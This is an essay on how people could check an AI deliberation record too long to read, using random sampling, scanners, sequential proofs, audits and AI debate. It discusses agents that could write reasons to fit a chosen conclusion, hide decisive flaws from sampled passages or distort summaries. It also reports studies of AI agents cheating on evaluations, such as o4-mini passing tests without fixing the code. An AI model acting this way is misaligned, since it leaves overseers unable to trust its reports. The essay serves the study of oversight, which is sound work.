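# How people could verify an AI deliberation record too long to read

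## What an AI deliberation record is and what a check must show

A deliberation record is the stored text of everything that AI systems wrote, read and exchanged while working towards a conclusion. Records of moral reasoning would be the hardest to judge. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that AI systems could one day do in days or years the moral thinking that would take people centuries, and that large decisions should rest on the result. The record of such a deliberation would be far longer than any person could read, and people could not test a moral conclusion by running it, as they can a computer program. They would have to decide whether to trust the conclusion based on whatever checks they could make.

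### The long reflection and its faster version

The proposal grew out of an older idea called the long reflection. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have argued that once humanity is reasonably safe from catastrophes that could end it, it should take the time to work out what is of value before starting irreversible projects such as settling other star systems. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects proposed lengths for this period that range from "centuries (or more)" to perhaps a million years. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes as a society that does not know its destination but is well placed to find a good one, partly because it keeps its options open and arranges collective deliberation so that better arguments win out over time.

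Ord's version of the long reflection does not depend on advanced AI. In a comment on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), he explained that it would come before superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain). It would ideally last thousands of years, have no formal structure and use narrower tools such as theorem provers.

The idea that AI could compress reflection into less time came later. *For A Deep Reflection*, by the blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, suggests that AI-assisted reflection might at some point achieve much more in a few years than humans could in 1,000. His guest essay for Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress, is titled *Can AI do philosophy?* and points out that philosophy needs no physical experiments, so it could move quickly once large numbers of capable AI systems exist.

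The change of speed also changes who does the checking. Ord describes past moral progress as the work of philosophy, politics, civil society and religion over thousands of years. In a process like that, anyone can object along the way, and each generation learns what it is like to live by the previous generation's ideas. In the compressed version, most objections come from other AI systems, and people join near the end, when a conclusion and a very long text already exist.

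One reader of *For A Deep Reflection* objected that every step of reasoning can go wrong, so a long run of steps with no contact with the world risks a catastrophic mistake. If a conclusion depends on a single chain of 10,000 steps, and each step is right with probability 0.9999, the chance that they are all right is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. Real deliberation is less fragile, because several arguments can support one conclusion and later steps can correct earlier errors. But people have fewer chances to catch errors when the whole process takes only a week.

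### The proposal to hand decisions to AI

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, June 2026) makes the most developed recent case for relying on such reasoning. It argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on moral questions and revise their values as they learn. Its reasons are that such systems could be more virtuous than people, better at difficult decisions and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change.

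It also sets six conditions. There should be strong evidence that the AI systems are not scheming, either from consistent good behaviour when they could misbehave or from research into their inner workings. They should be good at philosophy and interested in moral truth, which surveys of professional philosophers could help to establish. They should remain willing to change their values, but their preferences should be coherent enough that they do so only for good reasons. Their intelligence should match the decisions they are given. They should have a record of good decisions on smaller matters, such as running a company. After that, there should be a period in which people make the high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI. If a handoff comes early, Bentham's Bulldog would ideally add a legal process for humans to take back control.

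All six conditions describe the AI system rather than a particular piece of reasoning, so a system could meet every one of them and still go wrong on a given question. The essay suggests that people could find out whether a value the AI endorses is objectively right by asking the AI, once they have some assurance of its philosophical aptitude. A deliberation record offers a different sort of evidence because it bears on how the system reached a particular conclusion.

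Bentham's Bulldog argues against giving people the last word at all, on the grounds that an amateur with a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves would only make them worse. Until people have some way to tell that an AI system reasons better than they do, this comparison assumes what a check would have to establish. Carlsen's wins show how strong he is, but moral philosophy has no comparable test. *Can AI do philosophy?*, also by Bentham's Bulldog, accepts that philosophical answers are generally unverifiable, and gives odds of about 60% that the world could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions.

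People at the companies that build AI also disagree about a handoff. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI work at Meta, publicly opposed a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that people should have agency over the future. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the account of his own views the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quoted him as writing that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Whoever is right, people still need to judge AI reasoning, because even a government that makes every decision itself but takes advice from AI has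 to decide when the advice is good.

### What the record contains

A record would open with the prompts, which contain the question people put to the systems, instructions and reading material. Most of the record would be working text, such as drafts, notes and the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers. Where many agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) work together, the record would also include the messages they send to assign sub-questions, report back and raise objections. It would also include abandoned lines of argument, votes between competing positions, and the summaries that carry results from one stage to the next.

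Those internal summaries matter because the model relies on them to continue its work. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in long runs it often works for a while, summarizes what it has done and continues from the summary. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (James Tillman, Forethought, 2026) describes an extreme version, in which a model writes 8,000 tokens (a token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of an English word), software deletes all but the last 4,000, and the model continues from those. The paper also cites a software test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was still improving its work at the end of a billion-token budget, after tens of such condensations, though it had written only about 2 million of those tokens itself.

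An operator who stores only the summaries a model carries forward loses most of the reasoning, so no one can check it. A mistake the model makes while summarizing can also spread to later steps, because they build on the summary rather than the reasoning behind it.

Tillman also mentions a swarm of around 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. For an example on a realistic scale, suppose that 10,000 agents each write a million words, somewhat less than Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in the software test. Together they produce a record of 10 billion words, or 10 million passages of 1,000 words each.

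Suppose too that people asked the agents whether adding a happy person always makes the world better, which is a real question in population ethics. On the total view it does, because the value of a population is the sum of everyone's welfare. On the critical-level view, a new life makes the world better only if its welfare exceeds some threshold, and makes it worse if its welfare is below that threshold. If the threshold is 2, adding 10 billion people with a welfare of 1 each is worth plus 10 billion on the total view and minus 10 billion on the critical-level view. A civilisation that acted on the wrong view could do immense harm while believing that it was doing good. In the example, the agents deliberate for some days and decide in favour of the critical-level view.

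At 250 words a minute, the record takes about 667,000 hours to read. One person reading eight hours a day, every day, would need about 228 years. Ten thousand people could finish in under nine days by reading 1,000 passages each, but each of them would have read only one ten-thousandth of the record. If the passages were dealt out at random, two that contradicted each other would go to the same reader only about once in 10,000 times. The readers could write reports for one another, but those reports would be summaries that somebody would have to check.

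### Six questions inside "can we trust it?"

A reader in this position can check a passage for flaws, meaning errors, misstatements or manipulations that a competent reader could in principle recognise. Most flaws in 10 billion words would not change the conclusion. A flaw is pivotal if the conclusion would have been different without it. Finding every flaw in the text would still answer only part of what people mean when they ask whether they can trust the record. That question covers at least six separate questions, and the example record could fail any one of them independently of the others.

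| Question | How the example record could fail | What the question concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Is the record authentic? | Someone rewrote 200 passages after the agents had finished | Access to the deliberation |
| Are its steps sound? | An early passage confuses "not worse" with "better", and thousands of later ones rely on it | Integrity |
| Is the summary faithful? | The summary reports near-unanimity, but the agents split 6,100 to 3,900 | Access to the deliberation |
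| Was anything omitted? | No agent ever asked whether animals count as part of the population | Integrity |
| Did the recorded reasons produce the conclusion? | The agents favoured the critical-level view from the start and wrote the arguments to fit | Integrity |
| Is the conclusion correct? | The agents reasoned honestly and well, and the critical-level view is still wrong | Correctness |

Integrity here means that the systems carried out the deliberation honestly and competently. Unsound steps count against competence, and so do reasons written to fit a conclusion already chosen against honesty. An omission is a consideration, option or question that the deliberation never took up, so no passage in the record shows it. An omission counts against integrity if a competent inquirer would have raised it, but hardly at all if nobody could have been expected to think of it.

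Authenticity and faithfulness come earlier in the order of checking. Checking authenticity requires provenance, meaning evidence of which system produced the text, when, and from what inputs, and that nobody has altered it since. Without provenance, the record could be a forgery, and even a careful reading may reveal nothing about the agents. An unfaithful summary can also mislead anyone who reads only the summary, even if the deliberation behind it was excellent. If the deliberating agents distorted the summary on purpose, that is also evidence about their honesty.

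Reasoning can have integrity and still reach the wrong conclusion, just as an honest and careful jury sometimes convicts an innocent person. A lazy jury also sometimes reaches the right verdict. Integrity is still worth checking because moral conclusions have no answer key, while the process of reaching them leaves traces. *Legitimate Deliberation*, an essay on what could justify trust in an AI's reasoning, lists dozens of marks of good reasoning, including valid steps, fair treatment of rival hypotheses, survival of attempts at disproof, and the absence of any push towards a chosen result. A reader can look for the first three in the text, but the last concerns what drove the text, which the text itself may not reveal.

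The essay also distinguishes endorsement from legitimacy, and any check has to account for the difference. Alice endorses Bob's opinion on a question if she expects that she would adopt his probability for an answer once she learned it. Legitimacy is the ideal of reasoning that Alice ought to endorse. An AI system that aimed to maximise endorsement would probably exploit some weakness in how people judge. In the worked example, a record that the agents wrote to pass inspection could look better to its readers than an honest one.

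The value of a finding of integrity depends on how reliably honest and competent moral reasoning reaches the truth, which is seriously in doubt. Dai argues that people do not understand the nature of philosophy well enough to know how to fix their own failings at it. If so, the standard of competence that a checker would apply is also uncertain.

People also disagree about what "correct" would mean. Bentham's Bulldog proposes that if there are no objective moral facts, AI systems should follow a compromise modeled on a parliament in which each moral theory holds seats in proportion to how many people would accept it after ideal reflection. A correct conclusion would then be an accurate forecast of that reflection. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* notes that the result of reflection may depend on the path it takes, so a person who read the same books in a different order could end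 up with different values. If so, two deliberations carried out with perfect integrity could reach different conclusions without a mistake in either.

The strangeness of a conclusion also shows little about whether it is right. Bentham's Bulldog expects the right moral view to look bizarre to people today, but also allows that a sufficiently wrong answer is a sign of bad reasoning. People who find the agents' verdict on population ethics repugnant cannot tell from the verdict alone whether it is correct but strange to them or the result of bad reasoning.

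There are five main views on how people could judge such a record. The first would have people read random passages and use them to estimate how common flaws are in the whole record. The second would have opposing AI systems search the record for faults and bring the most serious ones to human judges. The third relies on a summary short enough to read, with every claim traced to the passages that support it. The fourth would rerun the deliberation by putting the same question to the same or other AI systems, without showing them the first results, to see whether they reach the same conclusion. The fifth is that no inspection of the record can be enough, because the text may not show what the agents left out or what actually led them to their conclusion.

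## The case for reading a random sample

Auditors who face more transactions than they can examine often check a random sample and judge the whole set from it. People could check a deliberation record the same way, by drawing passages at random, asking competent readers to look for flaws in each one, and using the results to estimate how common flaws are in the whole record.

A random sample suits a record too long to read because what people learn from it hardly depends on the record's length, only on how many passages they read. In the example, one reader would need about 200 hours to read 3,000 passages, which would support the same conclusion about the rate of flaws even if the record were a thousand times longer. Fixing the text before drawing the sample at random also prevents the agents from steering flaws away from it. If they knew in advance which passages people would read, they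 could write those carefully and leave weak arguments elsewhere.

### What a clean sample shows

If a share p of the passages is flawed, the probability that n randomly chosen passages are all sound is (1 − p)^n, which falls quickly as n grows. *SignalCount* (2026), a paper on estimating how many documents in a collection meet some criterion, gives the example of a 1% rate, at which a sample of 1,000 contains no match only about once in 23,000 tries.

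If readers find no flaws in n randomly drawn passages, the 95% upper bound on the rate of flawed passages is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is the rate p at which a sample would still have a 5% chance of being clean, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so p ≈ 3/n. Any higher rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/n. That probability would also depend on what people had reason to believe before they read the sample. The formula assumes independent draws. Readers who never draw the same passage twice are slightly less likely to miss every flaw, so the bound is a little higher than it needs to be, as *SignalCount* notes.

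If 3,000 randomly chosen passages are all sound, the upper bound on the share of flawed passages is 0.1%, which still allows 10,000 flawed passages among 10 million. A clean sample of this size is good evidence against widespread faults. If the agents had misdescribed the total view in 2% of passages, for instance, a random sample of just 300 would miss the error about 0.2% of the time. But the clean sample is almost no evidence about a single pivotal flaw, because 3,000 passages have only a 0.03% chance of including any particular one.

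| Flawed passages in the record | Chance that a sample of 3,000 includes at least one | Chance that a reader notices at least one, if readers notice 70% of the flaws they see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 3% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 88% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The last column matters because readers can miss flaws. The detection rate is the probability that a reader who sees a flawed passage notices the flaw. If it is 0.7, each draw exposes a flaw with probability 0.7p, and the bound becomes 3/(0.7 × 3,000), or about 0.14%, which allows about 14,300 flawed passages. Reading 3,000 passages at this detection rate gives the same bound as reading 2,100 perfectly. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which applies the rule of three to tests for harmful outputs from AI models, gives the same 0.14% for a test suite of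 2,100 prompts with no harmful result.

People would have to measure the detection rate separately, for example by planting flaws, and it may differ greatly between kinds of flaw. If the agents wrote a misleading argument so skilfully that only one reader in ten would notice the flaw, the bound for such arguments would be 1%, or 100,000 passages.

The reported rate of AI cheating can depend on how transcripts are reviewed. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, studied AI agents on a set of cybersecurity challenges where earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% to 3.4% of transcripts. They reviewed all 1,518 of their own transcripts in four stages, using AI judges, software checks and people, and found cheating in 37.1% of the successful attempts made under ordinary instructions. The figures have different denominators and cover different models, so the gap does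 not measure how much the earlier audits missed, but it is still a reason to distrust a low count from a light review. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) argues that a count is meaningful only alongside its sampling rule, target behaviour and error criterion. Anyone reporting "no flaws in 3,000 passages" would need to state how the passages were drawn, what counted as a flaw and how often the readers were wrong.

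### Stopping early, and the cost to true claims

The rule of three suits people who decide in advance how many passages to read. Reviewers might prefer to question an AI system as they go and stop once they have enough evidence, but a bound for a fixed sample doesn't hold if they can stop whenever the results look good. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a procedure that lets them do both. A language model defends one fixed claim to a person who could not have produced the argument, and the person decides whether to accept the claim by checking small parts of the argument.

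The running example is the claim that a conference schedule contains no conflicts. Before the dialogue begins, the organiser writes down every requirement the schedule has to meet. Ten sessions produce 100 requirements. Each session has one, that its speakers and room are available, and each of the 45 pairs of sessions has two. In each round the organiser picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant schedule entries, and compares them with the original records. If the schedule contains a conflict, at least one requirement fails, so each round has at least a 1% chance of picking one that fails. The model's answers cannot lower that chance, because the model cannot change the list or the records.

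The organiser keeps a running measure of the evidence, which starts at 1. Each pass multiplies the measure by 1/q, where q is an upper limit on the probability that a false claim passes a check. A failure ends the review with a rejection. If the organiser carries out checks correctly 90% of the time, q is 1 − 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.991, so each pass raises the measure by about 0.9%. The organiser accepts the claim when the measure reaches 20 and rejects it if time runs out first.

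The threshold of 20 keeps the chance of accepting a false claim to at most 5%. When the claim is false, each round multiplies the measure by 1/q with probability at most q, and otherwise the review ends and the measure drops to zero. The measure therefore never grows on average. Since it also starts at 1 and never falls below zero, its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds whatever strategy the model uses and whenever the organiser stops. In the schedule example, acceptance takes 332 passed checks, more than three times the number of requirements, because random draws repeat and the organiser sometimes makes mistakes.

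Zhang and colleagues show that a true claim is sure to pass only if the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly in every round, so each extra round of review adds a chance of rejecting it by mistake. If a reader wrongly fails 1% of the checks a true claim should pass, and one failure means rejection, the claim passes a 300-check review with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%.

At the same error rate, readers of the example record would report about 30 flaws in 3,000 sound passages, so a sample with no reported flaws would almost never occur. One remedy is to count a flaw only if a second reader, working separately, also reports it. If the two readers' mistakes were independent, a sound passage would fail once in 10,000 times, and a true claim would pass all 300 checks about 97% of the time. But two readers who each notice 70% of flaws would both notice only 49% of them, and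 the bound from 3,000 passages would rise to about 0.2%, or 20,000 flawed passages. Showing the second reader the first one's report might recover some of that loss, but the second reader might simply defer to the first.

No one yet knows how well people would carry out such checks. Zhang and colleagues simulated the procedure with language models in both roles, but the models did not follow its rules for choosing checks and accepting claims.

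### What a reader can check in a moral argument

The guarantee covers only statements that are definitely true or false and that some procedure could decide. Zhang and colleagues explicitly exclude contested judgments. The agents' verdict on population ethics is such a judgment, so no number of passed checks could give it this guarantee.

Many smaller claims in the record would qualify. A reader can check whether adding 10 billion people with a welfare of 1 comes to minus 10 billion when the threshold is 2, compare a quotation with its source, test whether a conclusion follows from the stated premises, and see whether a passage meant to answer an objection addresses it at all. No similar check can settle whether a life with a welfare of 1 is good enough to be worth adding.

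Other judgments fall in between. Two competent philosophers might disagree about whether a passage presents the total view in its most plausible form. People could still sample such passages and record how often readers object, to estimate how often similar readers would object across the whole record. A high rate would be worth knowing, but a low rate is harder to interpret because the readers and the agents might share the same questionable assumption. It would make sense to report an error bound for the decidable claims and, separately, a rate of disagreement for the rest.

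### Unequal samples and election audits

A simple random sample is mainly the most common kind of text. If 20,000 passages in the example record are the agents' internal summaries, a sample of 3,000 would include about six of them. Stratified sampling corrects this by dividing the record into groups (strata) and sampling each one separately. People might read 1,500 summaries and 1,500 other passages. If all of them are sound, the rule of three bounds the flaw rate in each group at 0.2%, so up to 40 summaries and about 20,000 other passages could still be flawed. If only one summary is flawed, the chance of reading it rises from 0.03% to 7.5%, but the bound on everything else is looser.

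People should decide for themselves which passages go in which group. If the agents label their own text, an agent with something to hide can put a doubtful argument among the rough notes, where few people will read it.

Elections offer the best-developed example of sampling to check a decision. In a risk-limiting audit, which the statistician Philip Stark introduced in 2008, people examine randomly drawn paper ballots to test whether the reported winner really won. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will let a wrong result stand. In one common version, auditors keep a running measure much like the one in the schedule example. If the winner's reported share in a two-candidate race is 55%, each ballot for the winner multiplies the measure by 1.1 and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.9. With a risk limit of 5%, the auditors confirm the result when the measure reaches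 20. If the reported shares are right, this takes about 600 ballots on average, even when millions of people have voted. If the measure stays too low, the auditors count every ballot by hand.

Such a small sample is enough because every ballot counts equally. In a race with 10 million votes and a 55–45 result, the wrong candidate can win only if at least 500,000 ballots were misread, and errors on that scale are easy to find.

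Part of the example record has the same structure. Suppose the agents settled the question by a vote of 6,100 to 3,900. People could draw agents at random, read each one's final verdict and confirm the outcome after about 130 agents on average. But this would not check the reasons for the votes. One mistaken argument that persuaded just over 1,100 agents to change sides would reverse the result, even if the count was accurate. There is also no equivalent of the full hand count, so when the evidence falls short, people can only read more or decline to accept the conclusion.

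### Letting AI scanners choose what people read

AI systems can read an entire record before people read any of it, and people who evaluate AI models already use them this way on a smaller scale. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, had more test transcripts than its staff could read. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that spot-checking may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a scanner that gave each transcript to three AI reviewers, along with a list of known ways to cheat and information about the intended solution. Each reviewer rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases where the ratings averaged at least 5. People then confirmed each instance of successful cheating.

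In 498 software tasks, CAISI found only two in which OpenAI's o3 had looked up a newer version of the code it was supposed to repair, and five in which o4-mini had written code that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. A random sample of 50 of o3's transcripts would have missed both o3 cases about 81% of the time.

People may never see what a scanner fails to flag. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a similar monitor on examples of cheating that people had already identified. Because the monitor may miss other instances, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds. Testing on known examples doesn't show how well a scanner detects kinds of cheating that nobody has noticed yet. To find out, people have to read a random sample of the transcripts the scanner didn't flag.

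Suppose a scanner flags 50,000 passages of the example record. People read 1,000 of them at random and confirm flaws in 400, which suggests that about 20,000 of the flagged passages are flawed. They also read 3,000 random unflagged passages and find no flaws. If the readers miss nothing, then by the rule of three there could be up to about 10,000 flaws among the unflagged passages, so the scanner probably caught at least two thirds of all the flaws. It found thousands that a random sample would have missed. But the upper bound on the flaw rate in the unflagged passages is still 0.1%, the same bound that 3,000 clean passages would have given for the whole record without a scanner.

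Precise estimates take far more reading. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), researchers aimed to have people grade 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each set of tests. They still struggled to find 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of how many violations the scanners caught had wide margins of error.

The fullest account of current practice is *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from AISI, CAISI and several other organisations. The researchers advise evaluators to define the purpose of the analysis, organise the logs (stored records of what an AI system did), read some of them, and turn the general question into specific signals to look for. Evaluators then build a scanner for those signals, validate it against human judgments and use the results.

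In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues looked for cases where an AI agent refused to attempt a cybersecurity task. A search for words such as "sorry" missed refusals worded differently, so they built a scanner from a language model. Its labels agreed with a researcher's on 99% of 400 validation samples. Reading those samples also revealed agents that had given up after declaring a task unsolvable, and the researchers widened their definition of refusal to include them. This is a reason for people to read some of the record even when the scanner is very accurate, since it looks only for what its designers thought to describe.

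Dubois and colleagues recommend stratifying the validation sample across outcomes, levels of uncertainty and scanner categories. If a scanner only flags problems, people should also review cases it did not flag. They leave open how large the validation set should be, but used 25% of their own data, which would be 2.5 million passages in the example record. Refusals are fairly objective, so one researcher could label them. For subjective features, they call for several human raters, because raters will often disagree. Whether a passage treats a moral theory fairly is a subjective question.

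Some flaws are visible only when two passages are read together. One passage may assume what another denies, though each looks sound by itself. The chance that a random sample of 3,000 passages includes both is about 1 in 11 million. Scanners could compare passages across the whole record, but they have trouble with long texts. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise breaking transcripts into smaller units, but they note that a scanner needs the full context to detect an inconsistency.

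### Rare flaws that decide the outcome

Engineers faced the problem of rare but decisive faults long before there were AI records to check. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) examines whether testing can show that software is safe enough to control an aircraft or a nuclear reactor. A typical requirement is a failure probability of one in a billion for a 10-hour mission, or an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* similarly concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

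To have a 95% chance of including one particular passage in a random sample, people would have to read 9.5 million of the record's 10 million passages. The sequential procedure of Zhang, Foster and Sedoc would require even more reading. If a false conclusion might rest on one bad passage in 10 million, each passed check adds so little evidence that even a perfect reader would need about 30 million checks.

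The benefit of combining several imperfect checks depends on how independently they fail. Three programs that each fail once in a million runs, and that decide by majority vote, would produce a wrong result about three times in a trillion if they failed independently. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can assume this independence for errors that come from human reasoning, and that confirming it by experiment would take as much testing as the original problem. Similarly, adding more readers for each passage raises the detection rate only if they tend to miss different flaws, and even perfect readers cannot find a flaw in a passage outside the sample.

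In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli allow one exception. They calculate that a system that receives only one input a month could meet the one-in-a-billion standard after 16 days of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. A finished record is similar in some ways, because its text is finite and AI systems can read it quickly. But Butler and Finelli add that a tester must also determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. In a moral argument, judging correctness is the slow part, and people cannot speed it up by giving the task to AI systems whose judgment they are trying to assess.

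Extreme reliability matters only if rare flaws can decide the outcome. A single flaw could invalidate a conclusion that rests entirely on one early passage, while 10,000 scattered flaws might not change a conclusion the agents reached by many separate routes. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents that act over many steps, finds that a clean test result limits the overall risk only when combined with a model of how much harm failures cause. For a deliberation, the corresponding model is an account of which passages the conclusion depends on.

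Defenders of sampling can reply that people should aim the sample at those passages. Statisticians use importance sampling to draw more often from places where failures are likely. They then correct for the uneven draw, so that a passage with ten times the usual chance of selection counts for one tenth as much in the estimate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies the method to language models that answer well over 99% of simple mathematics problems correctly, and finds that it saves the most effort where failures are most concentrated. If the conclusion of a deliberation record depended on 3,000 identifiable passages, people could read all of them. With a detection rate of 0.7, they would have a 70% chance of noticing a single pivotal flaw, compared with 0.02% for a simple random sample of the same size.

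Someone has to identify those passages, however. The agents that wrote the record are in the best position to list them, but an agent that wanted to hide a flaw could leave out the passage that contains it. People could instead count how often later passages cite each one. That requires less trust in the agents, but it would miss an assumption that thousands of passages use without citing it. A separate AI system could map the argument, but people would then have to check the map.

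In Zhang and colleagues' method, a reviewer without such a map can follow up anything that looks suspicious as long as a fixed share of the rounds stays random, but only the random rounds count toward the guarantee. If one round in five is random, the schedule example needs 1,663 passed checks instead of 332. Aimed questions may well find more flaws, but passing them doesn't strengthen the guarantee unless someone can show how likely they were to expose an error. An AI system with a reason to defeat the conclusion might be better at finding the step that matters. Cross-examination, in which one AI lays out its reasoning and another points to a single step as wrong, depends on that possibility.

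## The case for setting opposing AIs to find faults

An AI system assigned to refute the agents' conclusion could read all 10 million passages and pick out the weakest parts of the argument. It might find a single pivotal flaw nearly every time if it were capable enough, whereas a random sample of passages would almost certainly miss it. People would then have to judge only the disputed passage.

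Setting an opposing AI to find faults works because recognising a flaw is often much easier than finding it. A reader who would never come across a sentence in a long record that treats "not worse" as "better" can see the mistake within a minute once the opposing AI points to it. People don't have to trust the opposing AI. If it makes a false accusation, they can read the passage and reject it, and they have lost only some time.

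### From debate to cross-examination

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this kind of contest as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information, and one side's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this holds.

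A debate can be short even when the full argument is long. Suppose two AIs, Alice and Bob, disagree about how many prime numbers there are below a million. Alice states her total and the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

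Irving and colleagues also imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They continue until they disagree about one inference simple enough for the judge to check. Because Alice called this the first mistake, she has accepted everything before it and can't switch to an earlier step if her objection fails.

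Debates between people were less orderly. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work at OpenAI in late 2019 in which one person defended the right answer to a physics puzzle and another defended a wrong one. The dishonest debater often dodged questions or claimed to have meant whatever was convenient. To counter this, the researchers added cross-examination. A debater could question copies of its opponent as it was when it made a statement, and the copies did not know which part of the argument was now in dispute. The researchers could only approximate this with human debaters. A dishonest debater then had to settle every detail in advance or risk contradicting itself.

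Later theoretical work uses the same name for the simpler procedure of attacking one step in an argument already written out in full. A finished record suits this procedure well because, as long as the text is authentic, the agents can't revise it after they learn which step will be attacked.

### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) work out how much of a debate the judge has to inspect. They measure this in bits, each 0 or 1, and treat the reasoning as a circuit of gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate gives 1 if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate gives 1 if at least one input is 1.

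Suppose three agents vote on the critical-level view, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The votes are X = 1, Y = 0 and Z = 1, so the view has a majority. Alice claims it does not and writes out a value for each gate in a circuit that computes the result.

| Gate | Rule | Correct value | Alice's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X AND Y | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | X OR Y | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Z AND gate 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 (result) | gate 1 OR gate 3 | 1 | 0 |

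Bob names gate 3. The judge reads two bits to learn which of the four gates Bob chose, one bit for Alice's value there and two for the gate's inputs. Gate 3 is an AND gate and both inputs are 1, so it should give 1. Alice wrote 0, so she loses after the judge has read five bits. She could have made gate 3 look right by writing 0 for gate 2, but gate 2 would then have contradicted the votes. Since the votes are fixed, a false result always leaves at least one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs.

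In general, the judge needs at most log2(size) + 3 bits, where size is the number of gates in the computation. For 10 million gates, log2(size) is about 23.3, so it takes 24 bits to name a gate and 27 bits in all. Doubling the number of gates adds one bit. If each passage in the example record relied on two others, the judge would read three passages, which would take 12 minutes rather than the 200 hours needed for a random sample of 3,000.

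The paper's main theorem covers a much wider range of questions, the class PSPACE/poly. These are the questions a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, if it also had one crib sheet of moderate length for all questions of a given length. ("Moderate" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.) Irving and colleagues had already shown that ideal debaters could settle any PSPACE question before a judge who followed the whole debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the judge can read far less. One debater writes out how a careful judge would assess the debate, the other names an error in that assessment, and the real judge checks only the disputed step. The number of bits the judge reads grows with the logarithm of the question's length. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, no method can do much better, even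 if the judge chooses bits at random.

### Testing the assumptions on a moral argument

The theorem assumes that the judge can check each step by looking only at that step and its inputs, that the honest debater can always find an error if there is one, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Suppose the agents' case for the critical-level view, with its threshold of 2, comes down to this argument:

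1. The total view ranks 2 trillion people with a welfare of 1 above 10 billion people with a welfare of 100.
2. A life with a welfare of 1 is barely worth living.
3. It is unacceptable to prefer any number of lives barely worth living to 10 billion excellent ones.
4. The critical-level view avoids this result, because it counts each life with a welfare of 1 as a loss.
5. If one view has an unacceptable implication and a rival avoids it, the rival is better.
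6. So the critical-level view is better than the total view.

Step 1 is much like a gate, because anyone can check that 2 trillion is more than 1 trillion. But step 5 is reasonable only if the rival view has no equally bad implications, and a challenger could show that it has one. On the critical-level view, adding one person with a welfare of −10 counts as −12, while adding 100 people with a welfare of 1 counts as −100. The view therefore implies that creating one miserable person is better than creating 100 people whose lives are worth living. The judge would then have to decide which implication is worse, which step 5 doesn't settle.

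Irving and colleagues recognise that many judgments combine several lines of evidence, while a debate follows only one. One side can state an overall assessment and let the other attack any part of it, but they are sure this works only when the considerations combine in a simple way, such as by addition.

A flaw can also be an inconsistency between steps. The critical-level view ranks 2 trillion people with a welfare of 3 above the 10 billion excellent lives, because each of the 2 trillion adds 1 to the total. If a life with a welfare of 3 is also barely worth living, the view has the same kind of unacceptable implication it was supposed to avoid. Each step can look sound by itself if the meaning of "barely worth living" changes from one step to another. Cross-examination in its original form helps here, because a challenger could ask a copy of the agent that wrote step 2 for the highest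 welfare that still counts as barely worth living, before the copy knows why the answer matters.

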